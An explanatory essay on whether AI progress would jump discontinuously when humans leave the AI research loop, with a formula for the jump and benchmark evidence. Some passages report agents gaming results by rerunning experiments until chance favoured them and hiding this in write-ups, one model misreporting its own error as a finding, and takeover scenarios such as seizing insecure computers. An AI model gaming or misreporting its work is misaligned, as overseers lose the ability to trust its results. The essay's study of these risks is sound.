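# Would AI Progress Jump When Humans Leave the Research Loop? The Argument for a Discontinuous Takeoff and the Conditions It Needs

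## What a discontinuous takeoff is

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence (AI), the takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is discontinuous if a single advance during it puts some measure of progress far above what its past trend predicted. Such an advance is called a jump, or a discontinuity. A continuous takeoff has no jumps, though it may still be very fast.

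Many people who expect a jump think it will come when AI systems become able to improve AI without human help. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Others expect AI to become just as powerful, but gradually.

### How AI research works

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic improve their AI models in a loop. Someone has an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its data. An engineer writes the code to try it, and the team runs an experiment, usually on a small model because large ones are expensive. The ideas that work go into a training run, which uses many chips to produce a new full-size model. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts such a run at about three months. The team then evaluates the new model to find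 out what it can do and where it fails. Finally, someone decides what to keep and what to try next, and the loop starts again.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, sorts the human work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and tests, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments for crashes, fix bugs, and collect or generate datasets.

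By late 2026 AI did much of the engineers' share of the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) adds that AI generates and filters training data, and supplies the scores that steer the later stages of training. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and check the work. Checking can become a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this had happened with human review of code.

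People are "in the loop" as long as research can't continue without their work or approval. The handover is the moment when it can. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three degrees of not needing people. At "adequacy", AI research could continue with no humans at all, though with difficulty. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. A company could therefore pass adequacy and still have good reason to keep its researchers.

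### Measuring a jump

The usual definition of a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

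The example on that page is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against one another, and for years the best rating climbed fairly steadily. In 2007 it jumped by the equivalent of a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 95-year discontinuity. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a sudden catch-up to the old trend after a long stall does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at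 least 100.

On this scale the chess jump is small, and it shrank when AI Impacts measured it again. *Historic trends in chess AI*, which uses the top rating at the end of each year, dates the jump to 2008 and puts its size at four years. The size of a jump depends on the data, on whether the analyst treats past growth as linear or exponential, and on how far back the analyst looks. When growth seems to have sped up, AI Impacts waits for two surprising points in a row and then starts a new trend from the third. Later advances count as jumps only if they beat this faster trend.

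### Level, growth rate, speed and calendar time

People use "sudden" and "fast" for several different things. The made-up series below follow a measure of AI capability that starts at 1.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Jump in growth rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
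| Fast growth, no jump | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |

In the series with a jump in level, capability doubles every year except the fourth, when it grows 64-fold. That is six doublings, so the fourth year contains six years of progress at the usual rate, which makes it a five-year discontinuity.

A jump can instead be in the growth rate, as when capability doubles each year up to year 3 and grows eightfold each year after that. The fourth year brings three years' worth of progress at the old rate, so capability is only two years ahead of trend by the end of it, but the faster growth continues. Forethought distinguishes how much faster progress becomes from how long the speed-up takes to arrive. A tenfold speed-up that arrives over a decade is a large acceleration but not a jump.

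AI progress has already sped up on a smaller scale. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the newer pace, a year brings as much progress as 21 months did before, which is nine months ahead of the old trend. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports a similar estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they would earlier have gained in two. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of one year, far short of ten years.

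The last row of the table has no large jump. Capability doubles, then triples, then quadruples, up to a sevenfold gain in the sixth year. Each year's growth factor is only a little larger than the last, and no year gets more than about seven months ahead of the trend, whether the trend is the previous year's growth or the average since the start. Yet this series ends higher than the other two. AI Impacts similarly argues that a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though people might experience it as one if growth became fast enough soon enough. The online essay *Continuity Assumptions* compares a vertical cliff with a very steep slope, which looks like a cliff from far away.

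Continuous and discontinuous progress are harder to tell apart in real data. Companies release new models every few months, so any chart of the best available model rises in steps. A step is evidence of a discontinuity only if it is much higher than one would expect from the earlier ones.

How long a takeoff lasts is also separate from whether it is discontinuous, as *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* points out. If the table's columns stood for months instead of years, each series would finish in half a year and the five-year jump would become a five-month jump, but capability would still rise 64-fold in a single step. The older term "slow takeoff" blurs this distinction. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected continuous acceleration, popularised it as a name for that path, but *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff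 may well be shorter. In the table, for example, the smooth series passes 2,048 about halfway between years 5 and 6, while the series with a jump in level reaches it only in year 6.

### Progress over time and progress per input

Whether AI progress shows a jump can also depend on the chart's horizontal axis. Most charts use time, but others use an input such as computing power, data or research effort.

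The chess ratings jumped in the year when the Swedish association moved some programs from a 1.2-gigahertz machine to a 2.4-gigahertz one with about eight times the memory. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at about the same time. AI Impacts attributes the jump partly to the hardware and partly to the software. If the ratings were plotted against computing power instead of time, some of the jump would disappear, because that part was the usual effect of a faster machine. *Continuity Assumptions* makes a similar observation about AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, whose rise looks much less sudden when plotted against the amount of learning they did.

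The reverse can happen too. A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* imagined an AI system that begins to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. Its ability would rise vertically on a chart against computing power but follow a curve on a chart against time. Ordinary progress in algorithms has a mild version of this effect, because the same chips bring more capability each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

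Research effort is the input that matters most when AI takes over from researchers. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the leading companies had only a few hundred people working on software research, and that AI able to do their jobs could quickly raise the number to the equivalent of millions. Progress per unit of effort might then stay on trend while progress per year leapt, because far more effort went into each year. A smooth chart of AI progress against research effort therefore wouldn't refute the claim that AI will jump when humans leave the loop, since that claim is about progress over time.

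### Recursive self-improvement

Most people call AI that improves AI "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted out the uses in a 2026 note for METR and found that all of them involve some feedback from what models can do to how models get better. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any such feedback, so an engineer who writes training code with a chatbot's help already qualifies. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Still others require full autonomy. Anthropic uses the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and the AI Security Institute uses it for full automation with no human intervention.

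Recursive self-improvement also has an older, narrower sense. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. That sense excludes thousands of AI agents doing a company's research on its next model. Cunningham's survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records that Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the company's productivity compounds.

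The common core is that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more, whether or not humans still take part. Whitfill and Cunningham gave up the term for technical purposes, and their paper with Althoff and others separates several ideas that the term combines. "R&D automatability" means that AI can do research and development at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost. Regulation or slow adoption could still keep humans in those jobs. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Human labour has to stay constant, but it need not be zero. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capability reaches infinity in finite time.

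None of these definitions requires a jump. Feedback can build up gradually whether it is weak or strong, and with or without people involved. The speed of progress also doesn't show how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI research as a series of development cycles, finds that a system can begin to amplify its own improvements before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification.

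### Why a jump would matter

A jump would leave less warning and fewer chances to correct mistakes. If progress is continuous, moderately dangerous systems come before very dangerous ones, and developers can learn from the earlier ones. *Continuity Assumptions* gives the example of a model that has started to deceive its testers but is still bad at it. A jump could skip that stage, and developers would have to make the far more capable system safe at the first attempt. It could also give one company or country a decisive lead over all others, which AI Impacts thinks arguably requires a large discontinuity. Toner and colleagues warn that the acceleration might happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until its systems began to operate outside. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that research that needs fewer human researchers could put control of AI into fewer hands.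 Very fast continuous progress would bring some of the same dangers. Another reader of *Continuity Assumptions* saw no practical difference between a true jump and an AI that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The reply was that a developer could still halt the training partway, but that is correct only if the developer already has monitoring that works within hours and is willing to stop.

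## The argument from removing humans, and its two conditions

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good described an intelligence explosion at least twice before the 1965 version that made the idea famous. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design an even better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people could leave all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good (1962) sketched a route in which engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with that of a baby, and slightly more still on one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

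In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) turned the idea into a short argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the argument relies on each machine building a successor that is better at AI research than it is.

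Good's argument starts with a machine that is by definition far better than any person, so it doesn't cover a machine that is only about as good as a human researcher. Good had other reasons for thinking that the step from human-level ability to ultraintelligence would be short. In the 1965 paper, Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In the 1959 lecture, Good suggested that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", so we would go from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones in very little time. Neither reason involves machines designing machines. If Good was right about critical size, AI would arrive suddenly even if people did all the design work.

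Good also mentioned two things that would make the change less sudden. In 1959 he thought that research on AI for ordinary computers would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In 1965 he expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working very closely together. On that view, the explosion starts from the pace of people who already have capable machines helping them. Good didn't discuss how much of the gain would already have come from this partnership.

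### Yudkowsky and recursion

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson expected a gradual change, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares to the way gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with each technology giving inventors a new starting point.

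In the first post, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve its tools in secret and use them to make still better ones, until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse, hypertext and other tools in the 1960s with the stated aim of using better tools to build better tools. The team had a long head start and gave a famous public demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

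Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools improved but the people using them had the same brains as before. He listed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs, among the factors that explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

Yudkowsky explained the difference with compound interest. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 and thinks this is the power of recursion. After 50 years the friend has received $25,000. Reinvesting every payment at the same rate would have earned about $105,000. In *Hard Takeoff*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky writes the two cases as equations. A constant investment grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the returns are reinvested, the growth rate is proportional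 to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, so the growth is exponential.

People have made roughly exponential progress with brains that hardly changed, because knowledge helps them find more knowledge. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would add a second feedback loop. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out quickly, as each improvement failed to lead to another, or to explode. A steady takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

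A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that m can have any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Yudkowsky thought that the speeds people would consider normal are a tiny part of all possible speeds, and that an AI has no particular reason to progress at one of them. Another reader, Phil Goetz, replied that it does have a reason, because people will do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, so its progress will start at a human pace. I find no answer to this in the equations, which describe growth after the loop has closed but not how it closes.

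In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky predicted that the loop would close, causing a discontinuity, when an AI understood how to do AI theory as human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI theory, not just its own source code. Yudkowsky guessed that this ability would appear around when AI reached general human level, and expected the real explosion then, though it might be the end of a cascade that had begun earlier. This is close to the claim that AI progress will jump at the handover.

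The post also gives reasons for a jump that don't depend on humans leaving the research loop. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do, which weakly suggests that a few last changes to a mind can make it far more powerful. An AI might also suddenly gain much more computing power, for instance by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reduces the usual reasons for expecting a discontinuity to two, recursive self-improvement and a capability threshold. A threshold could produce a jump while humans were still doing all the research, so evidence for a threshold doesn't show that removing humans matters.

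### The argument in its strongest form

Later versions of the argument rely less on an AI rewriting its own mind and more on the number and speed of automated researchers. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* compares the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading company with an automated workforce more than 100,000 times as large, working day and night. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. The automated workforce might improve them by five orders of magnitude in a year, or ten years of progress at the old rate.

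Combining this with Yudkowsky's recursion gives the following argument:

1. Improving AI is mostly mental work, such as thinking of ideas, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results.
2. AI systems will at some point be able to do all of this work without people.
3. Until then, people set the pace. However fast the machines become, they have to wait for human work and approval.
4. The AI systems that replace the last people will be far faster, cheaper or better at the work than those people were, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.
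5. When the last people leave, the pace of research therefore leaps from a human one to a machine one.
6. Better research also produces better AI researchers, so the pace keeps rising afterwards.
7. AI capabilities therefore rise far above their past trend soon after the handover.

The leap in step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. Recursion enters only at step 6. It can make the growth after a leap much larger, but it doesn't explain why a leap would happen at the handover, because AI can help improve AI long before people leave.

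### Why self-improvement without people is not enough

Suppose a company's AI systems learn to do all of its research at exactly the pace of its human staff. If the company then sends the staff home, its AI improves itself without human help, but progress is no faster than before. It could even be slower, since AI that has reached Cotra's "adequacy" can barely keep research going.

Self-improvement can also stop. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once, perhaps by half, and then never improves again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise allows that recursive self-improvement may only multiply the speed of progress by some amount, or fizzle out.

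Now suppose instead that the AI systems are 100 times faster than people, but the staff's only remaining job is to spend an hour approving each month's work. Although the AI is much faster than the staff, removing them saves only that hour, because nearly all of the benefit came before the handover.

For AI to jump when people leave, then, two conditions must hold:

- **AI must far outdo the people it replaces.** It must be much cheaper, faster or more effective at the work they were still doing.
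- **The jump must come when people leave.** They must still be holding research back just before the handover. Otherwise most of the gain comes earlier, and probably gradually.

These two conditions are a reconstruction of what the argument needs, but they fit how some participants describe the disagreement. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher, worried about a scenario in which the best AI would be twice as capable as a human for a few months and then someone would suddenly deploy one that was 10,000 times as capable. He expected AI to pass through three and four times human ability first. AI might improve itself on that path too, for example by designing a new system that learned faster and gradually overtook it. In Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), the researcher Buck Shlegeris summarises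 Christiano's reason for expecting such a path, which is that a system that is fairly good at improving itself should come before one that is very good at it.

### Two imagined laboratories

*Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer agilecaveman (2018), comes close to the second condition. A double crux is a question whose answer could change the mind of either side in a disagreement. In the post's example, a laboratory finds an economical way to remove people from the process of improving AI. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks progress will now escape the limits of human researchers. Someone who expects a slow one thinks people were only a small part of the process by then, so the laboratory has only sped up "a 10% portion of a process". The crux is how large a part of the process people were just before they were removed.

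The post describes a laboratory for each answer. The first has only two real AI researchers, who automate everything they can. They start very complex programs and seldom check on them. Eventually one of the resulting AI systems takes over starting the programs. But the programs take as long to run as before, and improving them is still hard for both people and AI, so the takeoff is slow.

In the second laboratory, many people work on AI that can improve itself. They spend their time thinking up and judging arguments and experiments, and the experiments are quick to run. Then a breakthrough in brain scanning lets the laboratory copy all its researchers into software, where they think 100 times faster. Human thought had taken up most of the research time, so research speeds up enormously and the takeoff can be fast. The author finds both laboratories somewhat implausible, but not impossible.

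The two cases differ in how researchers find good ideas. If most ideas are wrong and only large computations can show which are right, faster thinkers will still spend most of their time waiting for results. They will help a great deal if most ideas are right but take a long time to think of. The author believed AI research was more like the first case and leaned towards a slow takeoff, but thought both were possible.

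The first condition also appears in the post. Suppose that human researchers find one 50% improvement every few months, and that artificial researchers find such improvements 50% faster. The author says the takeoff would still be "slowish", even with no people involved. The outcome also depends on how well the artificial researchers judge their own work. In another example, 1% of the changes they propose are real improvements. Their tests recognise all of these but wrongly approve 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 proposed changes, they would accept 100 good ones and 297 bad ones. If good and bad changes have equally large effects, the system gets worse.

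The post adds that people might be a small part of the process but slow it down disproportionately, in which case removing them would bring a much larger gain. This caveat matters more than its brief treatment suggests, because whether "a 10% portion" allows a jump depends on what the 10% measures.

### A formula for the jump

A simple model puts both conditions together. Take a research project that would need one unit of time if people did everything without AI. AI does a share f of the project, counted in the time that unaided people would need for it, and works s times as fast as they would. People do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks follow one another, the project takes

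T = (1 − f) + f/s

The first term is the time people spend, and the second is the time AI spends. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

After the handover AI does everything, and the project takes 1/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives J, the factor by which removing the last people speeds up research:

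J = T ÷ (1/s) = f + (1 − f)s

For example, suppose a project would take people 100 days without AI, and AI works 100 times as fast as people. If AI does half of the project, people spend 50 days on their half and AI spends half a day on the other, for a total of 50.5 days. AI alone would finish the whole project in one day, so J is 50.5. If AI already does 90% of the work, the project takes 10.9 days before the handover, and J is 10.9. At 99%, it takes 1.99 days, and removing people makes research only about twice as fast.

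| Speed factor (s) | Automated share (f) | Speed-up before the handover (1/T) | Jump at the handover (J) | People's share of the project's duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 91 | 11 | 91% |

The first row fails the first condition. People still do half of the work, but AI is only twice as fast as they are, so J is 1.5. When AI is faster than people, J cannot exceed s. The row with s = 100 and f = 0.99 fails the second condition, because research is already 50 times faster before anyone leaves the loop.

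The speed-up before the handover multiplied by J always equals s. A hundredfold gain, for instance, can come as a twofold speed-up followed by a 50-fold jump, or the reverse. *From AGI to Superintelligence* compares an automated workforce with a few hundred human researchers, which gives the whole gain, s. This equals the jump, J, only if AI did none of the work before the handover (f = 0).

J measures a change in the rate of progress, so converting it to a discontinuity in years requires an assumption about how long the new pace lasts. If it lasts one year, AI makes as much progress in that year as it would have made in J years at the pace just before the handover, which puts it J − 1 years ahead of trend. A J of about 11 would reach the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial, while a J of 1.99 would produce a discontinuity of only about one year.

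### "Humans do only 1% of the work"

Removing people from a project can speed it up a lot even if they do only 1% of the work, as the last row of the table shows. Take a project that would need 1,000 days of unaided human work. AI does 990 days' worth of it 1,000 times as fast, finishing in just under a day. People need ten days for the remaining 1%, so the project takes about 11 days, and people account for 91% of that time. If AI does the remaining 1% at the same speed, the whole project takes one day.

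The 1% measures work, but the size of the jump depends on time. If h is the share of the project's duration that people take up just before the handover, the formula becomes

J = 1 ÷ (1 − h + h/s)

Even infinitely fast AI can't make J greater than 1/(1 − h), because removing people saves only the time they were using. If people take up half of the duration (h = 0.5), J is at most 2. A tenfold jump is possible only if they take up at least 90%.

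In agilecaveman's example, people's share of the research could mean their share of the time or of the work. If people take up 10% of the time, removing them speeds up research by 11% at most. If they do 10% of the work, and AI is 100 times as fast as they are, removing them makes research almost 11 times as fast. A company's report that AI does 90% or 99% of its research is therefore compatible with a large jump or hardly any. To tell which, one would need to know what share of its projects' time goes to the steps that people still do.

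### What the formula assumes

The formula gives every task the same speed factor. In practice, companies will probably automate the easiest tasks first, and AI may have a smaller speed advantage on the last ones. Suppose AI is 1,000 times as fast as people at the 99% of the work it already does, but only ten times as fast at the final 1%. J then falls from 11 to 5.5. If AI is only twice as fast at the final 1%, J is 1.8. The size of the jump therefore depends most on how fast AI is at the last work people hand over, which nobody can measure until AI can do that work.

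The formula also treats the last people as leaving all at once. If AI is 1,000 times as fast as people and its share of the work goes from 99% to 99.9% and then to 100%, research becomes 5.5 times as fast at the first step and twice as fast again at the second. The total gain is still 11-fold, but splitting it into more steps would make each one smaller. A large jump therefore requires AI to take over the remaining work quickly.

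Tasks also don't have to be done one after another. With a speed factor of 100 and an automated share of 0.99, people and AI spend almost equal time on the project. If they can work side by side, people hardly delay the project, and removing them gains almost nothing. But an approval that takes ten minutes of someone's work may hold up a project for a weekend, and the formula includes only the ten minutes. Research that often has to wait for people could therefore speed up more at the handover than you'd expect from their share of the work.

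The formula measures only time. It assumes that AI does each task as well as the person it replaces, and that the project contains the same tasks with or without people. Cheap AI labour raises the speed factor only if many copies can finish a task sooner by sharing it. The formula also omits experiments and training runs that no researcher can speed up, and including them would lower J.

Finally, the formula assumes that the speed factor stays the same through the handover. If the model that makes people unnecessary is also twice as fast as its predecessor at everything else, research will speed up by twice as much as the formula predicts. The extra speed would help little if the researchers stayed, because research would still have to wait for them. In the 1,000-day project above, doubling the speed of the AI while people still did their 1% would only shorten the work from about 11 days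 to 10.5.

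## The first condition: AI must far outdo the people it replaces

An AI researcher could outdo a human one by costing less, working faster or being more effective (having better ideas and making fewer mistakes). Each advantage speeds up research in a different way, but the formula for the jump combines them into one number, the speed factor s.

### Cheaper, faster and more effective researchers

If AI does a researcher's job at the same speed and standard for a hundredth of the cost, a company with 300 researchers could run 30,000 AI researchers for the same money. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Epoch estimates that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound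 that assumes cheap models, which a company probably wouldn't want for its hardest research.

More workers help only if they can divide up the work. In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that a company with 10,000 AI workers would find it nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. Similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, and someone has to find tasks for them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and a few people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty.

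Faster thinking shortens work that can't be divided among people. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which takes a person a day of thought and depends on the one before. The project takes 20 days whether one person works on it or a hundred, because the steps can't be done at the same time. An AI that thinks 20 times as fast needs one day. If each step also includes an experiment that runs for a day, the person needs 40 days and the AI needs 21.

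A more effective researcher chooses better experiments. If one in 20 of a researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, the researcher needs 20 experiments, on average, to find one. A researcher who succeeds one time in five needs only five, which saves computing power as well as time.

A large advantage in one respect may not make up for a weakness in another. If AI researchers cost nothing to run and thought instantly, but only one in 200 of their experiments worked, they would need ten times as many experiments per improvement as a person who succeeds once in 20. At a company whose chips were already busy all day, replacing the staff with this AI would cut progress to a tenth. On some problems, no number of mediocre researchers can replace one good one. A brilliant AI may also fail to speed up progress if it uses too much computing power. It runs on chips that the company could otherwise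 use for experiments, so if it needed most of them to think, it would have few left for testing its ideas.

### A day of expert work for under three dollars

Theoretical physics allows a clear comparison of cost and accuracy. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Most require applying known techniques to a new case. One is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Before modern AI agents existed, the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

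The agents received each problem without hints. They could write and run programs, and in one version of the test they could also search the web. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for about $116, or $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 for about $240, and the weakest of the five models solved 21. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after they checked with the specialists again, the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

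If a day of a physicist's time costs $500, the AI did a day's work for less than a two-hundredth of the price. Its advantage in speed is harder to judge, because the agents had up to eight hours for most tasks, and that limit guarantees only that they finished within about a working day. The accuracy figures come from one run per agent, and some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems, so an answer may have leaked. But neither is likely to explain a score of 98%.

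The test covers only a late stage of physics research, after someone has found a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues observe that when a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, which agents don't do well. Agents asked for new problems also tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers offer these as impressions, not measurements, and conclude that agents still need experts to set their direction.

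### Judgement and quality

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which depends more on judgement. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the same criteria that apply to Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to AI.

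The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues write that an employer would reject or send back all of this work. But they had dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

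Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness for fully automated research, where AI would have to judge its own results.

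A task that AI does to 82% of the required standard still needs a person, and the person's time limits the gain. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. AI drafts it in two minutes, and the employee spends three hours finding and fixing the mistakes. The report is ready about 3.3 times as fast as before. Drafting it in two seconds would hardly improve on that. If the AI still took two minutes but its draft needed only half an hour of correction, the report would be ready almost 19 times as fast as before.

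Epoch has also tested AI on AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, or one AI chip running for about four months. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, but its method, which seems to be copied from earlier ones, made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their training data also failed to match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

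Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result, but neither explained it properly in the write-up, and the researchers had to check every claim. This is one experiment with one target, and it used models from before September 2026. Owen and Bye say that models have improved very fast and now score far better than they would have a year earlier.

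Designing a study may be easier for AI than choosing what to study. The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar in their field has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also cite a more favourable analysis, which found that AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

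Today's AI doesn't meet the first condition across all of research. It is far cheaper than experts at well-defined calculations, and often more accurate, but worse at much of the work that needs judgement. The condition, however, applies to the AI that exists at the handover, which by definition will be able to do that work too. That AI will probably be much cheaper than people from the first day. Epoch, for example, began to automate its chart-making once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart, and there was no long period when AI charts were as good as human ones but just as expensive. An advantage in quality is less certain. AI that has only just matched good researchers at choosing experiments will be cheaper and perhaps faster, but it won't yet choose better experiments.

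### The time that AI cannot shorten

Even a researcher who thinks instantly has to wait for experiments. To include the waiting, let c be the share of a project's original duration that AI can't shorten, such as the time its training runs take. The rest of the project follows the earlier formula, so the duration becomes

T = c + (1 − c)[(1 − f) + f/s]

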